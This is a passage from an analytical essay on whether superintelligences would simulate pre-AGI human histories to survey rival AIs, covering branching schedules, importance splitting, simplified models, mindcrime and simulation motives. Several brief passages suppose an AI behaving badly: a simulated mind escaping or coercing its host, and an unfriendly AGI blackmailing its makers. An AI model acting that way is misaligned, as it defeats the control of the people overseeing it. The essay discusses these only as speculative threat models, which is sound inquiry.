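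| Doubling time | More than 1 year before | More than 10 years before | More than 30 years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 10^36 | 1 in 10^108 |
| 1 year | 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in a billion |
| 5 years | 87% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 10 years | 93% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20 years | 97% | 71% | 35% |

The objection defeats any version in which the simulator branches every second, or even every month. But if it branched two ways every five to twenty years, being ten years from the transition would be unremarkable. The doubling time that best fits a given distance from the transition is about 0.7 times that distance, which is about 17 months if our transition is two years away, seven years if it is ten years away, and 21 years if it is thirty years away. With ten continuations at each branching point, the branching points could be a little over three times as far apart for the same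 doubling time.

Tallinn gave no reason to expect one interval between branches rather than another. If we choose the interval to match our own position, the tree does not explain that position. A good answer to the objection must give an independent reason for a simulator to branch so rarely.

Research on extreme weather suggests one way to choose which moments to simulate. To study rare storms and heatwaves, climate scientists rerun a simulation from shortly before an extreme event with a small change, and they have found that the timing of the change matters. *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations* (Finkel, 2026) works out the best time to make the change in the tent map, one of the simplest chaotic systems. The map takes a number between 0 and 1 and replaces it with twice its distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Two numbers that start close together soon separate,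 because the gap between them doubles at each step.

Finkel treated any value in the top 1/512 of the range as an extreme event. He went back a few steps from each event, changed the value by about 1/16,384, and ran the system forward again. A change of that size takes five doublings to grow to 1/512, and making it five steps before the event worked best. The new runs were too similar to the original if he branched later, and the extreme event disappeared if he branched much earlier.

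More realistic models show the same trade-off. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, Finkel and O'Gorman found that the best lead time for branching before an event was roughly one to three times as long as a large eddy takes to turn over. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (2024) explains that heavy rain can come and go faster than the altered simulations diverge, so they have to be altered before the rain starts.

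A simulator that branched in the last second before a superintelligence appeared would also get a million nearly identical AIs, which is an inefficient way to learn about the range of possible ones. So the commenter is probably wrong that the most efficient search keeps branching to the very end. After the last useful branching point, the number of histories stays constant, so the simulated moments are spread evenly over the remaining time.

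How long that is depends on how fast differences spread through a civilization. Suppose, for illustration, that a change affects one person at first and the number doubles every year. It would reach eight billion people in 33 years, or in less than three if the number doubled every month. The simulator could usefully branch much later if it made a larger change. Replacing the head of a company that was about to build a superintelligence, for example, might change the outcome within weeks.

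The best timing probably also differs between species. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) cautions against expecting one ready-made method to work for every kind of extreme weather. A superintelligence would similarly need trial runs to see how quickly each civilization's histories diverge.

The simulator might also shorten the period before the AI transition. In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin support their thesis partly by observing that recent progress in computing, AI and biotechnology looks artificially accelerated, as if to reach the critical phase sooner. Shortening this period would save computation and leave fewer simulated people living decades before the end. But a civilization that has to hurry may build a different kind of AI from one that doesn't, so the simulation could become a less reliable guide to the AIs that real civilizations build.

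### Endings that share a past

The simulator also learns less from the tree's million endings than it would from a million separate histories. Two endings that branched apart in the final decade share the same species, religions, wars and institutions. If that species is unusually reckless, its recklessness will affect all the endings.

Evolutionary biologists have the same difficulty when they infer the traits of an extinct ancestor from its living descendants, because closely related species provide much of the same information. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (2008) measures this overlap by the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the species sampled. Adding more species to the family tree cannot raise this number above a fixed limit. In both of the trees it examined, 15 well-chosen species came close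 to that limit.

In the earlier example, half of all AI transitions produce an aligned AI, and the rate for a particular species typically differs from this by 20 percentage points. The total variance of a single outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which 0.2² = 0.04 comes from differences between species. Simulating more endings from one species averages out the rest of the variance but not that 0.04. Even a million endings from one species therefore estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as one history from each of six unrelated species, since 0.25/0.04 is about six.

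The simulator does much better if it spreads the same million endings over more species:

| Species | Endings per species | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 20 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.05 points |

This assumes that endings from the same species have nothing else in common. That favors the tree, because late branches also share most of their recorded history.

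Starting a new species takes more computation than adding another ending to an old one, so the simulator has to trade the number of species against the number of endings for each. Suppose it takes 10,000 times as much. The standard formula for two-stage surveys then gives an optimum of √(10,000 × 0.21/0.04), or about 230, endings per species, where 0.21 is the variance within species and 0.04 is the variance between them. Eight levels of two-way branching would produce 256 endings. About 98% of the computation would then go to early history.

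This weakens Tallinn's explanation for simulators who want to compare species. They would use most of their computation on the long shared pasts rather than the final years. Most of the simulated people might still live near the end if the early stages were mostly evolution before people existed, or if the simulator modeled those stages coarsely.

Late branching suits a simulator that wants to know how accidents affected one civilization, or to bargain with the other AIs that might have won control of its own planet. Tallinn's simulator was looking for a variety of interesting minds to talk to. A tree that branches mostly in its last few levels would suit it poorly, because it would find many variations on a few minds.

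### More runs where the outcome is uncertain

A simulator can also save computation by focusing on the more informative histories. A commenter on *Our Reality* explained this with poker. Suppose you want to know how much a poker program wins on average against other programs. You could have it play 100 million hands, but most of them would teach you very little. With a bad starting hand it always folds, and with a pair of aces it may always raise and win the same small amount because everyone else folds.

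The commenter's alternative is to proceed in stages:

1. Deal 100,000 sets of starting hands and play each one out 100 times.
2. Pick the 10,000 whose results vary most, such as a promising hand facing a large raise, and play each of these out another 1,000 times.
3. Find which shared cards produce the most variation in those games, and concentrate on them.
4. Repeat this at each later decision.

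The first two stages take 20 million plays. Poker researchers also need to reduce the influence of luck in practice. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) notes that simple averaging can be inadequate for matches between people and machines, even though these typically last several days.

The simulator has to reweight the results because it deliberately played some starting hands more often than others. Suppose 90% of starting hands earn nothing and the other 10%, which were chosen for extra play, earn two chips on average. The true average is 0.2 chips. But after the second stage, 11 million of the 20 million plays come from the profitable hands, so the raw average is 1.1 chips. To correct this, the simulator first averages the results for each starting hand, then gives every starting hand equal weight.

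The commenter calls this importance sampling, a name statisticians often reserve for methods that change the odds of events and then correct for the change. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) distinguishes importance sampling from importance splitting, which moves a group of simulations through stages towards a rare event. Both methods date from the 1950s. According to *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), a "mother" trajectory in splitting branches into several "offspring" when it reaches one stage, and the offspring that reach the next stage branch again.

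Splitting would greatly reduce the 10^8 runs that seemed necessary for an AI that arises in one history in a million. Suppose a history must pass six milestones to produce that AI, and one history in ten gets from each milestone to the next. The simulator starts 5,400 histories and keeps the 540 or so that reach the first milestone. It then makes ten slightly different copies of each, runs them toward the next milestone, and repeats the process through the sixth. After 32,400 partial runs, it can multiply the six success rates to estimate the AI's probability, with a relative error of about 10% under ideal conditions.

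The method is demanding because the copies must diverge quickly enough to count as separate histories, and the simulator must recognize at each stage which histories are heading toward the rare AI. Finkel and O'Gorman point out that abandoning runs early is appropriate when a present measurement predicts the later extreme well. For example, the average temperature so far is a good guide to whether a whole summer will be hot. If nothing predicts a future AI's values this well, the simulator must run histories to the end to learn which were worth copying.

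Splitting also changes which stages of history simulated people live in. About 5,400 histories run at every stage, because the simulator discards nine tenths of them before it makes new copies. If the stages are equally long and equally populated, simulated experience is spread evenly over all six. It grows exponentially toward the end only if the simulator follows every branch, as Tallinn's does.

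The poker method stops playing out a hand once the result is predictable. A simulator that did the same would stop running a history once it could predict which AI would result, perhaps years before anyone in that history built it. This is another answer to the commenter who expected us to be a fraction of a second from the end, because by then the simulator would usually have little left to learn.

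Uncertainty justifies only a limited number of extra runs. Suppose two groups of histories are equally common and take the same computation to simulate. The simulator minimises its overall error by dividing its runs between them in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a history in the group produces an aligned AI. A species with an even chance of building an aligned AI should then get about five times as many runs as one that succeeds 99% of the time. Miller and Turchin also say that a wider range of possible outcomes leads to more runs, but the advantage calculated here is modest. A simulator that also wanted to distinguish many kinds of unaligned AI might favour the species with the even chance more strongly.

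Reweighting corrects the simulator's estimate, but the extra runs still take place. If those runs contain conscious people, they will find themselves in uncertain situations more often than people in base reality do. The commenter who gave the poker example therefore predicted that, if we live in such a simulation, chance events with odds of around 50/50 should seem to drive history, and should lie behind important events more often than unimportant ones. The commenter had earlier joked about living in an importance-sampled simulation after a bullet narrowly missed Donald Trump.

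This prediction would be hard to test. People remember close calls and examine important events more carefully, so they will find more coincidences there in any world. Forecasts recorded beforehand would help, since we could check whether the odds were closer to even when more was at stake. But contests also tend to be close when both sides try hard to win, and they try hardest when the stakes are high. The prediction also concerns only events that affect what kind of AI a civilization builds, which may not be the ones historians or journalists consider important.

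Another participant thought that most of the variation probably comes from the kind of species and civilization that builds the AI, and only some from events close to its creation. If so, a simulator that focused on uncertain moments would put many of its extra runs much earlier, around the events that shape a species' character, and recent near misses would be weak evidence for the idea. A third asked whether someone who reliably steers the world towards a predictable outcome would then exist in fewer copies, and the commenter agreed. This would be true whether a civilization was certain to align its AI or certain to fail.

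## Whether the answer could be had without simulating people

In the estimates so far, every run contains a history full of conscious people. But a superintelligence that wants to know which AIs civilizations build has no use for the people in themselves. If a simpler model gave the same answer, the superintelligence could study billions of AI transitions without creating anyone who might wonder whether they were living through one. The argument's fourth premise, that the simulations contain conscious people, would then be false.

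### Working it out by reasoning

A superintelligence might not need to simulate any histories. Bostrom describes the AI in the Hail Mary proposal as simply thinking about what distant superintelligences would want. He also gives examples of rules that might help. One, which he offers only as an illustration, is that an AI that began as something like an emulated brain may be more likely to be friendly to humans than one that came from genetic algorithms, which evolve programs through mutation and selection. Another is that the time between some historical milestone and the creation of an AI might be a clue to the AI's values.

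Rules like these would not show how common each kind of AI is. Even if brain emulation reliably led to friendly AIs, the superintelligence would still need to know how many civilizations learn to scan brains before they find another route to AI. The rules would also not account for outcomes that depend on accidents, such as which of two rival laboratories finishes first.

The short note *Why we are almost certainly not in a computer simulation* (2021) argues that anyone able to simulate our universe could become almost arbitrarily intelligent almost at once, and would then lose interest in simulating it. Intelligence probably reduces the need for simulation but may not remove it. The best chess programs are programmed with the complete rules and play far better than any human, yet they still examine huge numbers of positions before each move.

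### The dispute over detail

A commenter on *Our Reality* argued that civilizations, like aircraft, should be regular enough for a simulator to leave out nearly all the detail. With the resources for one detailed Earth, a simulator could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones, maybe without conscious beings, and still predict roughly what kind of AI would result. Someone replied that our own world may not contain simulated molecules either, since the simulators could be fooling us. The next reply was that even individual conscious people may be too fine a detail. That second reply is the one that matters for the proposal, because a simulator could leave out molecules and still simulate people.

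Another commenter argued that the simulator can render trees and butterflies about as crudely as a video game does, but has to compute brains in enough detail that they make decisions as evolved organisms would. The commenter guessed that each brain might need 10^12 operations per second, or perhaps a hundred times more. Bostrom's estimates start at 10^14. The lower figure is plausible for a survey, because the simulator doesn't know exactly what kinds of organisms evolve elsewhere, and precision beyond that uncertainty would be wasted. But this is also a reason to drop the brains altogether if a simpler model of decisions is accurate enough.

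How accurate the model has to be depends on the question. Suppose a statistical model of societies is off by five percentage points, however many times the simulator runs it. In the earlier defence example, the superintelligence only had to find out whether 5% or 30% of rivals were aggressive, and it could do that with the crude model without creating any observers. A superintelligence that wanted to be within one point could not rely on the model alone. The model would also miss cases where the outcome depended on one person's choice, and any kind of AI that the model's designer hadn't thought to include.

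One participant saw the advantages of simple models as evidence that we are not in a simulation. If the number of simulations rises exponentially as their detail falls, we should expect to be in the least detailed world that can support sentient beings without looking obviously fake. Our physics seems far more detailed than such a world would need. Another participant pointed out that dreams and video games are full of inconsistencies, while physicists have found none in our world. This is some evidence against a low-detail simulation, but it is weak if simulators can fill in details on demand and edit memories. We can't infer from it how many models without people superintelligences run, because those models contain no observers.

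### Simulating only key decision-makers

The simulator could instead fully simulate only a few people and use stand-ins for the rest. Suppose a run includes eight billion people, of whom 10,000 have enough influence on AI to need full simulation. If the stand-ins are not conscious and the number of runs stays the same, the number of observers falls by a factor of 800,000.

The simulator might use the computation it saves for extra runs. If a stand-in takes 1% of the computation of a full person, each run takes about a hundredth of what it did, so the simulator can do a hundred times as many runs. Those runs contain a million conscious people for every eight billion in the original ones, so the total number of conscious people still falls by a factor of 8,000, although the number of simulated decision-makers rises a hundredfold.

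There is also a limit to how much computation the simulator would save by simulating fewer people. Simulating 10,000 people for 30 years at 10^14 operations per second each takes about 10^27 operations. Suppose that training the AI they build takes another 10^27. If the AI's values depend on the details of its training, the simulator has to run all of that training, so even removing all the people would only halve the computation.

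The main weakness of this method is that the simulator has to choose in advance which people to simulate in full. An unknown student might found the decisive laboratory twenty years later. The simulator could replace a stand-in with a fully simulated person when they became important, but it would then have to invent a past for them. Voters, employees and customers also constrain what powerful people do, and if their stand-ins reacted unrealistically, that could change which AI emerged.

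### A cheap predictor and a few detailed runs

A simulator can combine a crude model with a small number of detailed histories. It runs both from the same starting conditions, checks how often they differ on whether the AI is aligned, and uses the difference to correct the crude model's results from millions of other starting points.

Suppose the crude model and the detailed simulation disagree in one case in twenty. The difference between their results is then zero 95% of the time and plus or minus one otherwise, so its variance is at most 0.05. Estimating the correction with a standard error of one percentage point takes 0.05/0.01² = 500 detailed runs, compared with 2,100 in the earlier example, which had no crude model. If the two disagree in only one case in a hundred, 100 detailed runs are enough. Using the crude model therefore leaves between about a twentieth and a quarter of the original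 observers.

The method would probably still require simulating some people, because the simulator needs the detailed histories to check how accurate its crude model is. It would also predict rare outcomes badly. If a kind of AI arises in one history in a million, 500 detailed runs have about one chance in 2,000 of including it, so a predictor trained on those runs would almost certainly have no example of it to learn from.

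### Which models would be conscious?

Whether the substitutes leave fewer observers depends on what consciousness requires. Bostrom assumes that synapse-level detail would be enough for experience, but not that it is necessary. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a page about the harm an AI could do to minds inside it, says that a model almost certainly doesn't need neural-level detail to be a person. A model that treats some parts of a mind abstractly might still compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious, even if it represents a range of possible people instead of one exact individual.

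The table shows whether each model would contain conscious people on three simple views.

| Consciousness requires | Brains simulated at synapse level | Simplified people | Statistical model of a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living tissue | No | No | No |
| The brain's fine-grained computations | Yes | No | No |
| The right organization of thoughts and decisions | Yes | Probably | Probably not |

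If consciousness requires living tissue, the proposal fails however much detail the simulators use. A small cast drastically reduces the number of observers only on the fine-grained view. On the last view, the stand-ins may be people too. If they are, the simulations in the example would contain a hundred times as many observers, because stand-ins take only 1% of the computation and the simulator does a hundred times as many runs.

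The discussion of *Our Reality* also raised the question of whether a program has to run to produce consciousness. One participant recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that, for any possible simulation, an infinite universe contains an enormous lookup table that translates something as simple as the flow of time into the simulation's successive states. If such tables count as minds, they vastly outnumber the minds that anyone simulates on purpose, and we can infer almost nothing about where we are from the motives of superintelligences. The proposal therefore depends on a theory in which consciousness requires an actual computation.

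### If all superintelligences end up alike

A superintelligence would need neither simulations nor a substitute for them if every civilization's AI turned out the same. Bostrom suggests that sufficiently enlightened individuals might all reach the same preferences, or that societies with AI advisers and reliable ways of modifying themselves might be drawn towards shared values. He doesn't think the lack of such convergence on Earth so far is strong evidence against it, because technology will profoundly change the conditions. He also suggests that failures of alignment might all point in the same direction, which would make at least the unaligned AIs more alike.

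A superintelligence already has one piece of evidence in its own mind. If it has reflected for a million years and still wants paperclips, it knows that reflection doesn't lead every mind to universal moral values. But it can't tell from this whether other civilizations' failures also produce paperclip maximizers.

Convergence on policies would help a simulator less than convergence on values. If all superintelligences respected borders whatever their goals, a simulator would not need to study them for defence, but it would still need to know what potential trading partners want. Even identical goals need not make superintelligences allies. Bostrom gives the example of superintelligences that each want high reward for themselves, and so would gain little from the existence of another with the same desire. A simulator that knew all its rivals were like this could predict their goals without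 studying their origins, but might still have to arm itself against them.

The simulator may need to run some histories to find out whether AIs converge. If 300 independent histories all end with the same kind of AI, the simulator can be about 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1% of cases. The histories would have to involve different species, and they might have to continue long past the AI transition if the AIs converge only as they mature. Convergence is therefore a strong objection to a very large survey, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

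### Where a run would stop

Following a simulated superintelligence to maturity would take an enormous amount of computation. On Bostrom's figures, simulating one second of a planet-mass computer takes as many operations as simulating about 70,000 complete human histories, even using the highest corrected estimate for each history. The simulated superintelligence would have the simulator's reasons for studying other civilizations, so it might fill that computer with transition simulations of its own.

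Running the simulated mind could also be dangerous, since it might be hostile, as Arbital warns. The danger is greatest for an AI whose makers have limited how it may use its intelligence, since a smaller mind inside it could be free of those limits. Even a mature superintelligence with no such limits might come to harm without the simulated mind escaping, for example by predicting a threat that mind would make and giving in to it.

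If the simulator stops earlier, it never sees the agent it wants to know about. One commenter on *Our Reality* compared this to studying human psychology by looking at the single-celled organisms that would evolve into humans. Because a superintelligence would keep developing long after the run had to end, the commenter thought a simulator preparing for war would do better to build weapons and study advanced game theory. The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty, because a superintelligence, unlike a single-celled organism, can try to preserve its goals as it grows. If it succeeds, the goals it starts with are the ones the simulator needs to know.

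As a compromise, the simulator could stop the simulation when the AI is a finished program but hasn't yet run at full strength, then study the code and test parts of it separately. Predicting what a finished program will do may be easier than predicting which program a civilization will write, so a simulator that could predict a superintelligence without running it might still need to simulate the people who build it. No method can predict what every possible program will do, but the simulator only has to understand particular ones. The simulator would still miss goals that form after the AI's release, perhaps through competition with other AIs.

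The simulator also has to decide how long to run civilizations that are slow to build superintelligence. Bostrom notes that delaying superintelligence may increase the computation a simulation takes if it runs until superintelligence arrives, but may reduce it if the simulation ends in a fixed year. Ending in a fixed year would save computation but would bias the survey. Suppose half of all civilizations build their AI within a century and 20% of those AIs are aligned, while the other half take longer and 60% of theirs are aligned. The true share of aligned AIs is 40%, but a simulator that stopped every run after a century would find only 20%. An accurate survey has to give cautious civilizations more time, so it would include more years of simulated life from them than from equally populous civilizations that hurry.

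Some of the minds in the final years before superintelligence might be digital. Bostrom suggests that the number and sophistication of digital minds may be doubling about every year. If these minds are conscious and the trend continues, stopping the simulation a year before superintelligence would avoid about half of the digital experience that would otherwise precede it.

### Mindcrime

Yudkowsky uses "mindcrime", a term Bostrom suggested, for moral harm inside an AI's own thinking, such as the suffering of trillions of conscious beings it contains. Arbital lists models of alien civilizations as one way this could happen. It describes a scenario in which readers learn that they are part of a superintelligence's thoughts about how life might evolve on a planet like Earth, and that the superintelligence is about to shut them down because they aren't producing enough useful information. The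 number of victims could exceed any real population, because an AI might consider many versions of each person.

An AI that wanted to avoid simulating people could use a test that Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, which labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test can answer "don't know" about some programs that aren't people, but to be useful it has to approve some that are complex enough to predict what people do. Such a test is hard to find because even a simulation of gravity could contain a person if the bodies in it formed a computer. An AI forbidden to use the most effective model of humans would look for the next most effective one, and Arbital warns that this model might turn out to be conscious for reasons nobody foresaw. One commenter added that the test itself might create people while examining a program.

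The AI researcher Paul Christiano, discussing this with Yudkowsky in the comments under the page, was more optimistic. He thought even a basic understanding of a person's moral views would let an AI avoid the worst offences, and it could ask about the doubtful cases. Yudkowsky feared that an AI might simulate trillions of people just to learn what humans would say about consciousness. His worry applies mainly to young AIs. A mature superintelligence may have answered the question long ago, and if it cared, it could use models it knew to be unconscious and accept some loss of accuracy.

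Many superintelligences would have no moral objection to simulating people. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't, though it might have a prudential one. Bostrom points out that if nobody can be sure of living in base reality, everyone has to consider that their own simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards.

Aligned superintelligences would not necessarily refuse to simulate people either. Bostrom observes that we tend to see the human race's existence as a great good, so it isn't clear to us that creating a human race is wrong. A commenter on *Our Reality* suggested that an aligned AI might think existence is generally good despite moments of suffering, or might end intense suffering quickly. Another imagined simulators so far above us that they had once ignored us as we ignore mosquitoes. Such simulators might accept the harm if they also created some happy human lives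 to offset it.

Moral restraint would do more to change who simulates people than to reduce how many people are simulated. Suppose that half of all superintelligences object to mindcrime and run 99% fewer conscious histories, while the other half change nothing. The total falls by only about half, and the indifferent superintelligences now run 99% of what remains. Miles was right that an aligned superintelligence could want the same information as a paperclip maximizer. But if aligned ones usually find a way to get it without creating people, most people in transition simulations would be created by a superintelligence that didn't care whether they suffered.

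## What share of all simulations would be pre-AGI human histories

The argument's fifth premise requires that, among people who seem to live shortly before an AI transition, those in transition simulations outnumber everyone else. Even if indifferent superintelligences fill their transition simulations with conscious people, those people might be only a small fraction of all simulated people, because other simulators may have other reasons to run human history. Nobody has observed a superintelligence's motives, so we can only work out what the comparison depends on.

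### What counts as "all simulations"

The share depends heavily on what we compare pre-AGI histories with. Here is one invented way for a superintelligence to divide the computation it uses for simulation:

| Use | Share of computation |
|---|---|
| Models with no conscious beings in them | 90% |
| Worlds whose conscious inhabitants know that AGI exists | 9.9% |
| Human histories run for entertainment, whose inhabitants believe AGI is still to come | 0.09% |
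| Transition simulations of humans | 0.01% |

Transition simulations use 0.01% of the computation for all simulations, 0.1% of that for simulations with conscious beings, and 10% of that for simulations whose inhabitants believe they live before AGI. If we add the histories run for entertainment, pre-AGI human histories use 0.1% of the computation for all simulations and 1% of that for simulations with conscious beings.

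Pre-AGI histories seem unlikely to be a major share of all simulations. Human engineers already simulate weather, aircraft and microchips, and a superintelligence would presumably have far more to design and predict. It is only slightly more plausible that pre-AGI histories would be a major share of conscious simulations. A civilization that moved into virtual worlds after its AI transition might live there for billions of years, and its members would know that AGI exists.

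The proposal needs to consider only simulations of pre-AGI human histories. People who believe that AGI is still to come can ignore simulations whose inhabitants all know it has already arrived, and because they know they are human, they can ignore simulations of aliens too. How often simulators choose to simulate humans therefore matters only if it varies with their motives, which it probably does. Descendants of humans who run simulations for entertainment might simulate almost nothing but human history, while simulators surveying possible rivals would include many other species.

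### Runs, people or observer-moments

The answer can reverse depending on what is counted. Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) quotes an example from the economist Robin Hanson in which simulators stage a party at the turn of the millennium so that one guest from the future can attend. The simulation lasts one night and contains the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it.

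Compare a trillion such parties, each with 100 people for six hours, with a single transition simulation of eight billion people for 30 years. Ignoring births and deaths, the totals are:

| Unit | All the parties | The transition simulation | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10^12 | 1 | One in a trillion |
| People | 10^14 | 8 × 10^9 | 0.008% |
| Person-years | 7 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 78% |

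Observer-moments, measured here in person-years, are the best unit for someone who wonders where they are now. Tomasik uses a similar unit, the "sent-year", which is the amount of experience a typical human has in a year. Simpler minds have less, and in one of his examples a fly has a hundredth as much.

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, a 2019 paper by Turchin, Batin and colleagues, mostly counts simulation runs. But it also considers weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses, because one could slice a computer lengthwise into two thinner computers that each run the same mind on half the energy. If every mind counted equally, this would double the count without seeming to add anything. Under the energy rule, a billion simulated people who each use a millionth of a brain's energy would count as much as a thousand biological people. If a superintelligence used less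 energy for its simulations, they would then have less effect on where we should expect to be. Bostrom's indifference principle is simpler and has no such weighting.

### A formula for the share

For each motive, let R be the computation that all superintelligences together spend on it, c the computation per run, and m the average number of human pre-AGI observer-moments in a run. The motive then produces

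M = (R / c) × m

of these observer-moments, and the share that comes from transition simulations is

share = M_transition / (M_transition + M_entertainment + M_resurrection + …)

with one term in the denominator for every motive. Models without conscious beings have m = 0, so they drop out, as do worlds where everyone knows about AGI.

If simulating brains takes most of the computation, as Bostrom assumes, the computation a run needs is roughly proportional to its number of observer-moments. The same amount of computation then produces about as many observer-moments whether it is used for many short runs or a few long ones, so the share of pre-AGI human histories depends mainly on how much computation goes to each motive for running simulations.

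Turchin and colleagues argue that the simulations that take the least computation should be the most numerous, much as people see nuclear explosions far more often on film than in life. This is plausible if we count runs, but a run may take little computation simply because hardly anyone is in it. Simulators get more observer-moments from the same resources by using less computation for each one, for example by leaving out everything but the minds. Tomasik suggests that lifeless processes such as weather and groundwater might take 99% of the computation in an accurate simulation of Earth. If a transition study needed all that detail and a game needed none of it, the game would produce a hundred times as many observer-moments with the same resources.

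In an infinite universe, every M might be infinite, so Bostrom proposes comparing densities instead. We would draw a sphere in base reality around the computer running our simulation, find what fraction of the observations inside are of a given kind, and see what value the fraction approaches as the sphere grows. The formula still works if each M is an average per unit of volume.

### What other simulators would want

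Turchin and colleagues list possible motives and guess how many runs some of them would require:

| Motive | Estimated runs |
|---|---|
| Confining a new AGI in a virtual world | 10 to thousands |
| Helping an unfriendly AGI to overcome or blackmail its makers | 10 to thousands |
| Working out what humans value | Just a few |
| Generating training data for an AI | Probably not many |
| Resurrecting the dead | Perhaps one |
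| Making unfriendly AGIs unsure whether they are simulated | Perhaps trillions |
| Learning which AGIs arise, or why we see no aliens | No figure |
| Entertainment | No figure |
| Controlling where most observers find themselves | No figure |

The largest figure does not support the proposal. Those runs would simulate AI transitions, but their purpose is to make every possible hostile AGI afraid to harm humans, in case it is being watched. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets relies on the same uncertainty. A simulator that ran 10^12 human histories for deterrence and 10^8 to learn about other AIs would create many people in our position, but only 0.01% of the runs would be for learning. We could then be in a simulation of an AI transition even if the proposal were wrong about why it was run.

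The motives also differ in what would make a simulator stop. Someone conducting a survey would stop when the estimate is good enough, and someone resurrecting the dead would stop when everyone has been resurrected. Someone who enjoys human history, or thinks it good that such histories exist, may never have a reason to stop.

A simulator that wants to control where observers find themselves has even less reason to stop running simulations. Turchin and colleagues imagine a benevolent AI that runs so many good simulations that a person in any given situation is probably in one of them, which would protect people from hostile AIs that create suffering. For its simulations to contain 90% of the people in our position, it would have to create nine times as many of them as exist everywhere else. Two AIs with incompatible plans would keep trying to outnumber each other until they ran out of resources.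 Turchin and colleagues doubt whether the plan is feasible or desirable. But an AI might combine it with resurrection, which helps to explain why they rank resurrection among the most probable types of simulation even though one run might be enough to resurrect people.

Entertainment is probably the most serious competitor. Turchin and colleagues note that most simulations people create today, counting films, games and books, are for entertainment. They also mention a proposal by co-author Yampolskiy to give each person a simulated universe, and expect these universes to be full of simulations of human history. If ten billion people each ordered one history, a survey of 10^8 runs would make up about 1% of the total. A forum summary of *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* adds that games would tend to be set in our period because it is the most interesting. Entertainers might therefore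 choose the same years as a superintelligence studying AI.

*Our Reality* argues that our world would make poor entertainment. History has no satisfying plot, atrocities go uncensored, and most of us have dull roles, whereas people who play historical video games spend more time as kings than as peasants. This last point is weaker if the king's subjects are conscious, because nearly everyone in the game would then be a peasant, however exciting the player's life is. It is stronger if the game uses non-conscious extras, because then the conscious people should mostly have interesting lives.

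Moral and religious aims are harder to assess. A superintelligence might want to create people and give them a happy afterlife, as Turchin and colleagues mention, but it could presumably create them directly in the afterlife. It would need pre-AGI history only if it thought, as some religious thinkers do, that hardship improves people. Training and testing are a more practical motive. A superintelligence might put a new version of itself into a simulated AI transition to see whether it behaves safely. From the inside, this simulation would look just like one run to learn about rivals.

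Simulated societies could also run simulations of their own. Turchin and colleagues describe a simulated 23rd century that runs thousands of 22nd centuries, each of which runs thousands of 21st centuries, so that one simulation contains millions of periods like ours. But the computer in base reality does all the computation, so nesting can divert resources towards pre-AGI history but cannot increase the total. Jenkins expected simulators to end their runs early to prevent nesting, in which case there would be little of it.

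### Three cases

In the first scenario, a survey of 10^8 human histories runs alongside a modest amount of recreational simulation. The recreational simulators use 1% of one planet-mass computer for a year, which gives them about 3 × 10^47 operations. At 10^36 operations per history, which is within the corrected range for Bostrom's estimate, they can run about 3 × 10^11 histories. The survey is large by statistical standards, but it makes up about 0.03% of the runs.

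This assumes that every run in the survey simulates humans. If the survey divided its 10^8 runs evenly among a million species, only a hundred would simulate humans, or about three for every ten billion recreational histories. The length of the runs matters too. Suppose the recreational runs cover all of human history, with 100 billion people living 50 years each, and the survey runs cover only the last 30 years, with eight billion people. If all 10^8 survey runs simulate humans, they provide 0.03% of the observer-moments in those 30 years, but 0.0015% of all pre-AGI observer-moments.

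The survey's share of the runs shrinks as simulation becomes more efficient. The number of runs it needs depends on how precise the answer has to be, while people who set aside a fixed amount of computation for recreation can run more histories when each takes less. The survey makes up about 0.5% of the runs if each history takes 1.5 × 10^37 operations, the top of the corrected range, and 0.0005% if each takes 1.5 × 10^34, the bottom.

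If no other motive produces pre-AGI human histories, transition simulations would instead be nearly all the simulations of people in our position, whether there were 10^8 of them or 50. This could happen if superintelligences find recreation a poor source of pleasure, as Bostrom suggested they might, or if entertainers prefer fantasy worlds. Transition simulations could still be a negligible part of all simulations. If a superintelligence ran other simulations on just one planet-mass computer for a million years, 10^8 transition simulations would take about three trillionths of the total computation.

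Having few runs would also make it more likely that we are in base reality. If one real human history in a hundred leads to a superintelligence that runs the survey, and each survey has 50 runs, Bostrom's formula implies that only a third of people in our position are simulated.

In the third case, many superintelligences repeat the survey. Those that have never met cannot share their results, so a thousand of them might run 10^11 histories in total. If only one of the thousand also ran recreational histories, on the scale of the first case, the surveys would make up 24% of the total. With about 3,000 superintelligences and still only one running recreational histories, the surveys would make up half. But if every superintelligence ran both kinds, the surveys' share would be 0.03% again, however many superintelligences there were.

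Repetition therefore helps the proposal only if surveys are more widespread than recreation. They may well be, since a superintelligence with almost any goal could have some use for information about rivals, while only some would enjoy human history. This seems to be the best argument for the fifth premise. Its weakness is that a single superintelligence that enjoys human history could simulate it an enormous number of times. If it used a hundred million planet-mass computers for a million years, it could run about 3 × 10^27 histories, as many as 3 × 10^19 superintelligences each running a survey of 10^8 histories.

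### Tomasik's estimate

Tomasik gives one of the few explicit numbers for how common simulations of periods like ours might be, though he needs it for a different purpose. He wants to know whether people who try to do good should concentrate on the far future. If superintelligences run many short simulations of our period, any help we give to those around us now happens in all of them, whereas our efforts to shape the far future matter mainly in base reality. He writes the ratio of long-term to short-term impact as

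L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of experience in the far future, which he sets at 10^4 because some future minds may have extremely intense emotions. D is a discount for how hard the far future is to influence, which he sets at 10^-3. E/N is the ratio of the experience on Earth over the next century or two to all the experience in an average civilization's later computations, and it may be below 10^-30. F is the fraction of that later experience that belongs to simulated planets about to colonize space, a stage that roughly matches the period before an AI transition.

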